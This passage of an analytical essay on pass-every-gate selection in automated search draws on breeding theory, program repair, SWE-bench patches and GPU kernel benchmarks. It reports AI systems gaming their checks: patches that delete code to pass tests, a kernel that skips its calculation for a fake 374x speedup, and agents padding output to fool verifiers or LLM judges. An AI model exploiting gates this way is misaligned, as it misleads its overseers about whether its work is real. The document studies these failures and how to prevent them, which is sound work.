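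Cohen and colleagues also prove that passing the tests one at a time never takes more effort than passing them together, and sometimes takes less. From (0, 0), the applicant can move to (0, ¼), pass one test, and then move to (1, ¼) and pass the other, for a total distance of 1.25. The applicant has passed both tests but no longer meets the first one's standard. An automated search has the same loophole if a candidate can change between gates, for example if a repair step rewrites a program after its safety check. Running every gate on the final version closes this loophole.

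### Slack gates in an experiment

Tightening a slack gate does not change which candidate wins until the gate rejects that candidate. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) observed this in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, where a small language model proposed rules for scheduling factory jobs and for deciding which computing tasks vehicles should hand over to roadside units. In each session they applied three increasingly strict sets of gates to the same 20 proposals and, for each set, promoted the passing rule with the best training score. The middle and weakest sets led to the same choice in all 100 sessions of one task and 99 of 100 in the other.

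That result is not very surprising, because the middle set was barely stricter. It rejected only 2 more of 119 separate test rules for scheduling and 2 more of 310 for the vehicles. The strictest set did change some promotions. On the vehicle task, it cut the lead of the model's rules over randomly generated ones from 0.102 to 0.062 on held-out data. It made no clear difference on scheduling.

Chen and colleagues got better scheduling results by adding the random proposals to the model's pool, though they had not planned this analysis. It makes sense that improvement has to come from the proposals when the gates are slack. The model had only half a billion parameters and ran on a laptop. All three sets of gates also judged the same fixed pool, so the experiment tested how gates filter proposals but not how a proposer adapts to them.

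### Ten units of effort

Suppose the proposer does adapt, and the search has ten units of effort to spend on each candidate. Gate A requires three points of one property, and gate B requires two points of another. Each point of either property or of the objective takes one unit of effort. The best plan is to spend three units on A, two on B and the remaining five on the objective. A fourth unit on A would add nothing, because exceeding a gate's requirement has no value. Both gates bind, and both multipliers are 1.

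Now suppose that the search discovers a trick that satisfies gate A for half the effort without supplying any of the property.

| | Effort on gate A | Effort on gate B | Objective | Property A | Property B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tricks | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Trick for gate A | 1.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Tricks for both gates | 1.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |

The search puts the freed effort into the objective. The candidate passes both gates and its objective is 30% higher, but it has lost property A completely. The search now puts less effort into gate A than before, so "concentrates on the weakest gate" is a poor description of the failure. The multiplier on gate A also falls, from 1 to ½, because lowering the threshold by a point would now save only half a unit. A designer looking for the gate that most limits the objective would pick B, which still measures its property.

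The last row shows that a search with several tricks available will use every one that takes less effort than achieving the real property. A gate's rate of false passes therefore does not by itself determine whether the search will exploit it. The gate must also be one that some candidates would otherwise fail, and the search must find the trick. Finding it takes effort only once, so a trick that takes 12 units to find and saves 1.5 units per candidate has made up for that effort after eight candidates.

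### Cheap scores under a sum and under gates

Under a single weighted score, all the effort can go into whichever property raises the score most per unit of effort. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) proves this for people trying to raise their score under one such rule. They put everything into that one feature when each extra unit of improvement takes the same effort as the last, but spread their effort out when each unit takes more. An all-gates rule forces effort to spread even when the effort per unit is constant, because a surplus on one gate cannot make up for a shortfall on another.

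In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to solve math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Shortening an answer is easier than getting it right, and in their smallest model the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps while correctness dropped. In a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on the length reward to three quarters or half of its original value changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. Only a cut to a quarter had a clear effect.

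Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct, making correctness a gate for the easier reward. The gate stopped the rapid shift toward short answers under both training algorithms they used, but it did not always improve accuracy. With their own algorithm, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before any of this training, the model had scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers overlong. With GRPO, the standard algorithm, the gate raised accuracy on AIME by about 3 points but lowered it slightly on three of the other four benchmarks.

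Li and colleagues saw the same problem with language. In one phase of their reinforcement learning, they gave 0.7 of the reward for a correct answer and up to 0.3 for reasoning in the requested language. Between 44% and 82% of all reward went to wrong answers in the right language. In a second phase, they gave wrong answers no reward. That phase continued from the first with other settings changed, so it does not isolate the gate's effect on the final model. A separate run that rewarded only correctness reached the same accuracy, but the share of responses in the requested language fell from 99.4% to 8.7%.

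Multiplying the rewards can replace a strict gate when correctness comes in degrees. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that with a yes-or-no reward, multiplication and gating are the same. With a graded reward, multiplication makes the bonus for brevity grow with the answer's quality, so a bad answer gains little from being short.

When candidates must pass every gate, how easy a gate is to pass mostly affects when the search works on it. Effort may go to an easy gate early, because a little work there raises the pass rate quickly, but the threshold limits how much work is useful.

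The limit protects other qualities only if the gate suits the task. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes an agent trained with gates for concise behavior on every kind of task. On tasks that required a chain of tool calls, the agent learned from these gates to explore too little. The developers responded by rewarding thoroughness on those tasks, and brevity only where it did no harm. A gate can be slack on most tasks, with a multiplier of zero, and still have a large multiplier on a few.

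### Gates that test the same property

Whether the least valid gate deserves special attention depends on what the other gates test. Suppose three gates each test for a different property, and wrongly pass 1%, 1% and 20% of the candidates that lack it.

If all three gates test the same property, a bad candidate gets through only if every gate wrongly accepts it. With independent errors, that happens to 2 in 100,000 bad candidates. Halving any gate's false-acceptance rate halves that number, so improving the 20% gate is no more urgent than improving either of the others. If the errors are correlated, extra gates help less, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calculates.

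If each gate tests a different property, as in the earlier example of accuracy, speed and safety, a bad candidate that lacks one property only has to get past the gate for that property. Suppose the three kinds of bad candidate are equally common and each gate always passes candidates that have the property it tests. Then 7.3% of bad candidates get through, and 91% of those lack the property tested by the 20% gate. Halving that gate's rate cuts the total to 4%, while halving one of the 1% rates cuts it only to 7.2%. The least valid gate accounts for most of the bad candidates that get through even before the search has adapted, and repeated selection can make this worse.

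The number of candidates also affects which gates to choose. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) notes that when a system samples many solutions, it is acceptable for a verifier to reject some correct ones, as long as the ones it passes are reliably correct. When choosing gates for a larger search, designers should therefore give more weight to false passes than to false rejections.

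Gates that test the same property have another advantage, which Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) illustrate with a classroom example in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* Each unit of effort a student spends studying adds 2 points each to the test and homework scores. A unit spent cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 points, but only to that one score. Cheating therefore raises either score alone faster than studying does, but the teacher can still get the student to only study.

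Their example uses a weighted grade, but it also works with gates. Suppose the student needs 6 points on each score and each unit of effort takes an hour. Studying passes both gates in three hours, while cheating on both takes four. If the test were the only gate, cheating would take two hours and studying would still take three, so adding the second gate makes studying the faster way to pass.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that some weighting of the two scores makes studying the best choice if a student would need more than an hour of cheating to earn the points from an hour of study. Here the student would need 4/3 hours, with 2/3 spent cheating on the test and 2/3 copying homework. If the total were less than one hour, no rule that rewards higher scores could make the student only study. For instance, if each form of cheating gained 5 points an hour, the total would be only 0.8 hours. A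 third piece of graded work with its own separate cheat would raise it to 1.2 hours and make studying worthwhile again.

A gate that tests the same property as another deters cheating only up to its own threshold. If the student needs 6 points on the test but only 2 on the homework, the least effort is one hour of study, which gives 2 points on each, followed by an hour and twenty minutes of cheating on the test. The gate also fails to deter cheating if one trick works on both, which is the equivalent, in terms of effort, of a flaw that every gate misses. With a stolen answer key that added 3 points an hour to both scores, the student could get 6 points on each in two hours, instead of the three hours it would take by studying alone.

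### What animal breeders worked out

Animal breeders have the oldest worked-out theory of selection on several traits. They call the rule that a candidate must pass every gate "independent culling levels", as in *Multiple Trait Selection*, a textbook chapter by Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues. The main alternative is selection on an index, a weighted sum of the traits. A third method, tandem selection, improves one trait for some generations, then moves on to the next.

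In 1942 the geneticists L. N. Hazel and J. L. Lush compared the three methods for uncorrelated, equally important traits. They found that the index gave the largest expected genetic gain, followed by culling levels and then tandem selection.

Culling falls behind because each added trait forces the breeder to be more lenient on the others. *Genetic gains under three methods of selection* (Finney, 1962) shows that a breeder who keeps a fraction *P* of the animals, culling equally on *n* independent traits, must keep *P*^(1/*n*) on each trait. That fraction determines the selection intensity for each trait, which is the number of standard deviations by which the average of the kept animals exceeds the average of all animals. The table's intensities come from Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, part of an online breeding text, and its totals follow from the formulas when the breeder keeps 10% of the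 animals.

| Equally important traits | Share kept on each trait | Intensity per trait, culling | Total over all traits, culling | Total over all traits, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.755 | 1.755 | 1.755 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 0.86 | 2.57 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 79.4% | 0.36 | 3.58 | 5.55 |

With ten traits, selection on each one is about a fifth as strong as with one trait. The index outperforms culling by 18% with three traits and by 55% with ten, because a slight shortfall in one trait does not rule an animal out.

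Selection intensity is the same quantity as the pressure in the logarithm derivation. For a normally distributed trait, it equals the height of the curve at the threshold divided by the share kept. This is also the rate at which the logarithm of the pass rate rises per standard deviation of improvement in the average. A gate that passes 10% has an intensity of 1.755 and one that passes 90% has an intensity of 0.195, the same nine-to-one ratio.

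Young (1961), in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, extended the comparison to correlated traits and traits of unequal importance. For two equal, uncorrelated traits, the index beat culling by 19% when the breeder kept 80% of the animals, and by 9% when the breeder kept 5%. Negative correlation widened the gap. When the two measured traits had a correlation of −0.5, the index led by 22% when the breeder kept 10% of the animals and by 43% when the breeder kept 50%. At +0.5, the lead was only 3% to 5%. Competing software qualities, such as speed and thoroughness, probably resemble the negatively correlated traits.

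Young also calculated the best culling levels for traits of unequal importance. If one trait is three times as important as the other and the breeder keeps 10% of the animals, the best plan is to keep 11% on the important trait and 91% on the other. The minor gate then has about a tenth of the major gate's selection intensity. At a ratio of four to one, the best plan is to ignore the minor trait.

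In this theory, a trait's importance is its economic weight times its standard deviation times its heritability, which is the share of the measured variation that comes from genes the animal can pass on. Heritability corresponds to a gate's validity, since an animal may be heavy because it ate well. If two traits are equally valuable and equally variable but one is half as heritable, Young's figures imply keeping 14% of animals on the more heritable trait and 71% on the other. The breeder therefore selects less strictly on the less valid gate. A designer who cannot fix a poor gate can reasonably do the same when the property is merely desirable, but not when it is essential.

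All these comparisons assume that the goal is a weighted sum, which favors the index. Finney points out that an investigator may instead want to maximize one trait while keeping the chance low that others fall below set limits, and that culling may then compare more favorably. Young gives an example from Merino sheep, in which an index for fleece weight and the number of crimps in the wool was expected to reduce the crimps over the generations. A breeder could prevent that by choosing culling levels that held the number of crimps constant.

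The percentages are expected gains, calculated by assuming normal distributions, linear relationships and, for correlated traits, only two traits. Finney warns that the first round of selection already distorts a normal distribution, so the formulas usually overestimate later gains. Selection also uses up some of the genetic variation on which later gains depend. Both effects become serious within a few generations when breeders keep less than a tenth of the animals, and automated searches often keep a smaller share. Karpathy's agent kept 20 of 700 changes, about 3%. The formulas also assume that heritability is fixed, but a search that finds a trick for passing a gate makes that gate less valid as the search continues.

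## Program search: passing every test and still being wrong

A gate's validity depends on its rate of false passes, while its tightness depends only on how many current candidates pass, right or wrong. A gate can therefore be very tight even though most of the candidates that pass it are wrong.

Suppose a search tries 100,000 edits to a faulty program. Only one edit is a correct fix, but 500 pass the test suite, including the correct one. Although the suite rejects 99.5% of wrong edits, 499 of the 500 passing edits are wrong because correct edits are so rare. If 1% of the edits had been correct, the same suite would have passed about two correct edits for each wrong one.

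A test suite is an all-gates rule with one gate per test. Program search is the best-measured case of that rule because researchers can run more tests on the accepted programs, or read their code, and count how many are wrong.

### Automated program repair

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem well before language models could write patches. A repair system takes a buggy program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. It tries edits until the edited program passes every test. The tests that the original program already passed guard against regressions.

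GenProg, a repair system based on evolutionary search, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined GenProg's patches and those of two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They also built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality.

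| System | Bugs reportedly fixed | Bugs with a patch that gives the right output on every test | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

The first drop in each row came from broken gates. Some test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally means nothing went wrong, and ignored its output.

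The second drop came from patches that gave the right output on every test but were still wrong. GenProg produced 110 patches that gave the right output on every test, including the few correct ones, and 104 of them were equivalent to a single deletion. If a program crashes while handling some unusual input, deleting the code that handles it stops the crash, and no test fails unless another one exercises the same code. Some patches removed useful features or opened security holes. Kali did at least as well as the other systems, so their more elaborate searches seem to have added little.

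Qi and colleagues then fixed the gates by correcting the scripts and adding tests that exposed each wrong patch. When they reran GenProg on those bugs, it produced no patches. GenProg may have been unable to generate the correct ones. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's search space. Another possible reason is that most bugs had only one failing test. The unpatched program already passed all the other tests, so no partial improvement in the score could guide the search.

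The benchmark was also harder than it looked, because 36 of its 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*, dropped those and studied the remaining 69 with two newer systems, SPR and Prophet, varying how widely each searched. For 45 of the bugs, no search space contained a correct patch, and for most of the others, none contained more than one. Wrong patches that passed every test typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes a thousand to one.

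The exception was PHP, whose test suite had at least ten times as many tests as any other program's. Its ratio was only tens to one, and for three of its bugs every passing patch was correct. PHP is a single program and may differ in other ways, but *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) describes a separate study of 998 bugs that also found that patches were better when test suites had higher coverage.

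SPR and Prophet often found fewer correct patches when their search spaces were enlarged, even though the larger spaces contained correct patches for more bugs. Testing the extra candidates took time, and a wrong patch that passed the tests could block a correct one further down the list. A stronger proposer can therefore do worse than a weaker one if the gates stay the same.

Information from outside the test suite helped more. Prophet learned from past human patches which edits were likely to be right, and tried those first. Its standard search space held correct patches for 19 bugs, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct. For programs other than PHP, a passing patch picked at random would typically have been correct 1% of the time or less.

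### Patches written by language models

Language models start with much better odds because they are trained on a great deal of human code. The best-known benchmark for their patches has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A patch succeeds if it passes the tests for its issue.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that agents can pass 5.3% of these tasks without fixing the issue. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, cite a later audit in which 28.5% of the tasks accepted an incorrect patch. Both figures count tasks that can accept a wrong patch, which is different from the share of accepted patches that are wrong. These tasks inflate an agent's score only when its own patch is wrong and still passes, and the 5.3% of tasks inflated scores by just 2.3%.

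The gap is much wider when maintainers, the developers who run a project, judge the patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejection rate between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

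Whether this makes the tests invalid depends on their purpose. They seem fairly reliable for checking whether a patch fixes the issue, but they fail about half the time as a check on whether a project would want it. Part of the gap comes from qualities the tests didn't measure. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) notes that many patches that passed unit tests failed a project's broader checks because of style or hidden regressions. METR cautions against reading its result as a limit on ability, because the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

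Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request, a proposed change to a project, to check that particular change. Such tests can reject a correct patch that solves the problem differently, which makes the suite stricter but no more valid. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark of that name "flawed".

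Newer benchmarks try to grade what maintainers care about. FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, combines held-out tests with a rubric that maintainers wrote. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rubric covers behavior, regressions, style and the project's own conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. If good patches passed both benchmarks at the same rate, the odds that a passing patch is good would be about five times as high on FrontierCode. A stricter rubric probably rejects more good patches, so the real gain may be smaller.

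A maintainer's approval is also a gate that can pass patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. Many came with new tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the patch had worked.

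### The search for faster GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one step of a larger computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. AI companies care a lot about kernel speed. A search for faster kernels has three obvious gates. Each candidate must compile, give the right output, and run faster than a reference version.

Each gate tests a different property, so a kernel with one defect needs to get past only the gate that tests for it. The search is especially likely to exploit flaws in the correctness gate because it maximizes speed. A kernel that skips part of the calculation runs faster, so it scores higher if the correctness test misses the omission.

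KernelBench, the standard benchmark, has 250 problems at three levels: single operations, chains of operations, and whole neural networks. The reference version uses PyTorch, the most common AI software library. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an evolutionary search on the 200 problems in the first two levels. In each round, several language models wrote eight new kernels, using earlier successes as examples. Three AI checkers looked for errors in compilation, memory use and arithmetic, and the four most promising kernels then ran on real hardware.

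The average speedup fell from 3.13× to 1.49× after Lange and colleagues excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some of these tasks had needlessly slow reference versions, and others had outputs so small or so uniform that a wrong answer looked right. Individual kernels had gained fake speedups of 50× to 120×. If the average is an ordinary mean, a single 100× result among 200 tasks adds about 0.5 to it. The 1.49× describes only the remaining tasks, and kernels that exploited no loopholes might have achieved real speedups on the excluded ones too.

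The team then built a harder benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several inputs and starting conditions and times it in more than one way. The search still found real speedups there, of up to 2.5× on the forward pass, in which a network computes its output, and smaller ones on the backward pass used in training. Because the tasks were new, the results do not show how much the old gates had inflated any given kernel's measured speedup.

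Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, made that comparison directly by scoring the same kernels under the old gates and the repaired ones. They had seven frontier models write five kernels for each problem and kept the fastest correct one. Their first repair added hidden tests that reran each kernel with its inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel that failed any of these tests counted as incorrect.

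The second repair was to the speed gate. Modern Nvidia GPUs have special hardware for matrix multiplication, which PyTorch users can turn on for 32-bit numbers with one line of code and almost no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues turned on this hardware, which the original benchmark had left off, so kernels had to beat the speed users actually get.

With both the hidden tests and the realistic baseline, the speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On chains of operations, the realistic baseline alone cut the speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85×. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they cut the speedup from 1.37× to 1.17× before the realistic baseline lowered it to 0.90×.

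The two flaws mostly affected different problems. The baseline alone changed the results on 21.2% of problems, the hidden tests alone on 11.6%, and both on 2.4%. If the flaws had been independent, they would have overlapped on about 3.3%. The small overlap makes sense, because the baseline matters for heavy matrix work, while the shortcuts were easiest on simple operations.

The speed gate therefore let through more than the correctness gate did, though no model had to exploit it. Its threshold was too low, and a legitimate kernel that called the standard matrix library looked much faster than PyTorch. The correctness gate's failures were more striking. One GPT-5.5 kernel skipped its entire calculation on the test inputs, where the answer happened to be the same without it, and recorded a speedup of 374×. Zhang and colleagues use a geometric mean, which dampens such outliers. Over about 250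 problems, that kernel raises the mean by only 2.4% compared with a kernel whose speedup is 1×.

GPT-5.5's kernels still beat the realistic baseline on 53% of problems. With a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the matrix hardware by default, they averaged a 1.63× speedup on chains of operations.

After both repairs, 453 kernels from all seven models were still faster than PyTorch. Two other language models then audited these kernels. Both flagged six of them, and a manual check confirmed that four were exploits, just under 1% of the 453. The true number may be higher, because language models from different companies often make the same errors and the count excludes kernels that only one auditor flagged.

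The models wrote these kernels without seeing the hidden tests or getting feedback from them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that learned which hidden tests it had failed could adjust its kernels to pass them without fixing the underlying bug. Some shortcuts apply only to inputs of exactly the size used in the benchmark, and the code handles every other size correctly. Tests can catch these shortcuts by keeping that size and varying the values, but not by varying the size.

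A proof is a more valid gate than any set of tests. In *ProofWright*, Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025) had language models write formal proofs about AI-written kernels, and separate software checked the proofs. A faulty proof fails the check, so a mistake by the model cannot get a bad kernel accepted. The paper describes a kernel that compiled and passed repeated unit tests although its threads could interfere with one another when the input length was not a multiple of four. Nvidia's error-detection tool also missed the flaw.

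The drawback is that requiring a proof may well reject many correct kernels. ProofWright proved that 74% of the kernels for single operations were free of memory and threading errors, but it could prove that the kernel computed the right function for only 14% of the problems. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest saving proofs for promising kernels that have already passed ordinary tests.

### How evolutionary coding agents raise their scores

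Exploits are only one way to gain score. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected complete records of 121 searches into a dataset called EvoTrace. The searches used four evolutionary systems and five language models on 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. Each search ran for 100 rounds.

The most common edits changed numbers, such as a step size or a count of repetitions. Edits that made the code more efficient or replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer and more likely to raise the score. Adding or removing an outside software library was most strongly associated with improvement, but this was the one category on which the AI labeler and a human labeler did not agree well.

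Much of the work was wasted. About 30% of the lines a typical search added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The best program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most rounds went into branches that didn't produce it.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of searches and tuned only the numbers in them, using a standard optimization method and 24 trials. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the full search's best score. Late progress on the mathematics tasks was therefore mostly tuning, which is legitimate but less impressive than finding new algorithms.

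Each contest problem has a public score, which is available to the search, and a private score on held-out tests, so overfitting can be checked directly. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the two scores for 30 search-problem pairs. By their counts, the private score fell in 9 pairs although the public score rose, and in three of these it fell by more than 200 rating points. Both scores rose in another 9 pairs, and the private score did not change in the other 12. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 private rating points while another lost 1,610.

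### One added check

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, calendars and shopping. It grades an agent by checking each action that changes something against a reference solution. Exact checks cover details such as which email the agent replied to, and further checks cover order and timing. A language model judges whatever needs flexibility, such as the wording of a message.

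When the team used this verifier as the reward in training, one agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex, code-like text that contained no useful answer, and the judge passed them. This happened on search tasks, where the only action to grade is the final message to the user. The exact checks could verify little there, so the reward depended almost entirely on the judge.

Froger and colleagues added a second check, identical for every task, that judged the style of the message. This stopped the exploit in later training runs, and they saw no further reward hacking. The new check was no more rigorous than the first, since both were language-model judgments, but it tested for something the nonsense messages lacked. The researchers do not report how often the exploit occurred before the fix.

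They also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 recorded attempts by existing agents on the benchmark. When the verifier passed an attempt, it was right 99% of the time, compared with 53% for a judge used alone. The 99% may not hold for an agent that has trained against the verifier for thousands of steps.

### Does the search settle on the least valid gate?

"Weakest" can also mean least tight or easiest to satisfy, but the evidence on programs is mainly about the least valid gate. Gaia2 fits the claim best because its verifier combined gates of very different validity, and the exploit appeared at the least valid one, on the tasks where the other gates protected least. Program repair also fits, since GenProg's patches passed by deleting code that few tests exercised.

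The kernel results fit less well. The speed gate wrongly passed kernels on more problems than the correctness gate did, but its threshold would have been too low even without a search. Only the correctness failures show candidates adapting to a flaw in a gate, and they were concentrated on simple operations, where a shortcut is easy to write.

Arunkumar and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample. They trained a small language model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action. The policies were simple enough for a program to compute exactly which factors had determined each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. They then trained the model against several faulty verifiers and tracked both the reward and the true quality of the explanations.

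One verifier checked only whether an explanation gave the right decision, "allow" or "block", and ignored the reasons. It was almost useless as a gate for good explanations, since it ranked a better explanation above a worse one no more often than chance. Yet the model did not exploit this weakness. Nearly every explanation already passed, so the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps, and the true score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714.

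A second verifier checked whether the factors the model cited were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. It ranked explanations wrongly only about a fifth of the time. The model learned to pad its explanations with extra factors, and the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average. The more valid verifier did more damage because it rewarded padding, which the model could easily learn.

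That damage averaged 0.218 in the original setup but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in ten replications. Each run used a single verifier, so the experiment doesn't show how a search chooses among several gates. It does support the claim that a search exploits an invalid gate only if some candidates would otherwise fail it and the search can find the trick.

The effect of repairing a gate depends on how well the proposer can do without exploiting flaws in the gate. Once deletions no longer passed, GenProg could produce almost nothing else, so its output fell to zero. The kernel writers lost their average advantage but kept many fast, correct kernels. If the pass rate collapses after a repair, the designer cannot tell from that alone whether the new gate is too strict or the old successes were never real. Reading a sample of the rejected candidates would help distinguish the two.

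### Which exploits get reported

Researchers usually call a gate the weakest after something has gone wrong at it, so failures will always seem to gather at the weakest gate. A fair test requires measuring each gate's validity before the search begins, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with their verifiers. In the studies of program repair, kernels and Gaia2, researchers worked backward from results that looked suspicious or too good.

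Striking exploits also get more attention than gates that work. Studies that count every case are less alarming than the 374× kernel. Hidden tests changed the result on 14% of KernelBench problems, and private scores fell in 9 of the 30 EvoTrace comparisons. Even these figures probably overstate how often exploits occur in an ordinary search, because they come from benchmarks that people had reason to doubt.

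The opposite bias is harder to measure, because an exploit that passes every available check looks like a success. Several papers had analyzed GenProg's patches before Qi and colleagues checked whether they were correct. In one, researchers had human developers work with some of the patches and concluded that the patches took less effort to maintain than human-written ones. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising given that most of the patches just deleted code.

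## The set of passing candidates and how search reaches it

When Qi and colleagues repaired GenProg's gates, it produced no patches, possibly because its edits could not create a correct one. Whether a search can reach good candidates depends partly on the shape of the passing set, which contains every candidate that passes all the gates. The most important features of this set are its size, connectedness and boundary.

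### Size, connectedness and edge

The size of the passing set is the share of possible candidates that pass. Nobody can list every possible program, so it is usually more useful to measure how many of the available edits to the incumbent produce another passing candidate.

A passing set is connected if a search can get from any member to any other through single edits without failing a gate. Whether a set is connected depends on the proposer as well as the gates. Two regions may be separate for a proposer that changes one line at a time but connected for one that rewrites whole functions.

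The edge of the passing set consists of the passing candidates that at least one available edit would make fail. The best candidate is often on the edge, because the edits that would raise its objective further would make it fail a gate.

Adding a gate can split the set of passing candidates into separate pieces. Suppose a candidate is a point on a flat surface. One gate passes points between 2 and 3 units from the center, which form a ring. Another passes points no more than 1 unit above or below the center, which form a horizontal band. The ring and the band are each connected, but they overlap in two separate pieces, one on the left and one on the right.

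This can't happen if every gate's region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The overlap of convex regions is also convex, so in a search over numbers, blending two passing designs always gives another passing design.

Even a connected set of passing candidates can be very hard to find. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on planning problems such as scheduling shifts and choosing warehouse sites. Each model had one attempt per problem, with no solver and no feedback. The best model met every constraint on 65% of problems. Answers that met every constraint reached 89% to 96% of the best possible objective, depending on the model, so finding a passing answer was usually harder than finding a good one among those that passed. Choosing sites was an exception, because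 85% of answers passed but none came within 0.1% of the optimum.

The hardest task was dividing work hours among a crew. Each constraint was easy to meet alone, but the models met all of them together in only one of 120 attempts. Hours can vary continuously and the constraints are linear, so the passing set should be convex, with no gaps. The task was probably hard because that set was narrow.

### Why each added gate slows progress

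Suppose the incumbent sits exactly at the threshold of *m* gates. This also describes no-regression gates, which require each score to be at least as high as the incumbent's. A small random edit moves each score up or down with equal chance, independently of the others. It passes only if no score falls, which has probability

½ × ½ × … × ½ = 1/2^*m*.

With six gates, 1 edit in 64 passes, so the search needs 64 proposals on average for each one it accepts. A seventh gate doubles that to 128.

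If a score varies smoothly, reversing a small edit reverses its effect, so about half of all possible edits lower the score no matter how small they are.

This causes trouble for searches that adjust their own step size. *Memetic Viability Evolution for Constrained Optimization* (Maesani, Iacca and Floreano, 2018) describes a widely used rule that lengthens steps when more than about a fifth of them succeed and shortens them when fewer do. At the edge of two gates, a step that must also raise the objective succeeds only 1 time in 8, so the rule shortens the steps. Shorter steps don't succeed more often, so the rule keeps shortening them until the search barely moves. The paper also reports that step-size control in CMA-ES, a leading method for unconstrained problems, stops working properly under constraints. The low success rate at the edge of the gates is one likely reason.

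The probability that a change lowers none of the scores also depends on how the scores are correlated. If the changes in two scores are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, the probability that neither falls is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). That is 1/3 when ρ is 0.5 and 1/6 when ρ is −0.5. For *m* scores whose changes all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the probability is 1/(*m* + 1). This is because each change is equivalent to its own independent random draw minus one draw that all the scores share. No score falls if the shared draw is the lowest of the *m* + 1, and each draw is equally likely to be the lowest.

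| Gates at their thresholds | Edits that pass, independent changes | Edits that pass, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 7 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |

Agreement between scores therefore makes a large difference when there are many gates. Conflict between them can stop progress completely. For example, if six scores always add up to the same total, no edit can raise one without lowering another.

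The figure of 1 in 64 is too low for most software. A slack gate doesn't count toward *m*, because a small fall leaves its score above the threshold. Many edits also leave most scores unchanged. If each score has an 80% chance of staying the same and a 10% chance of falling, 0.9⁶, or 53%, of edits pass all six gates. About half of those change no scores, which leaves 27% that raise at least one score and lower none. A proposer that makes narrow, well-aimed edits can therefore succeed with many more gates than one whose edits affect every score.

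### What outright rejection hides

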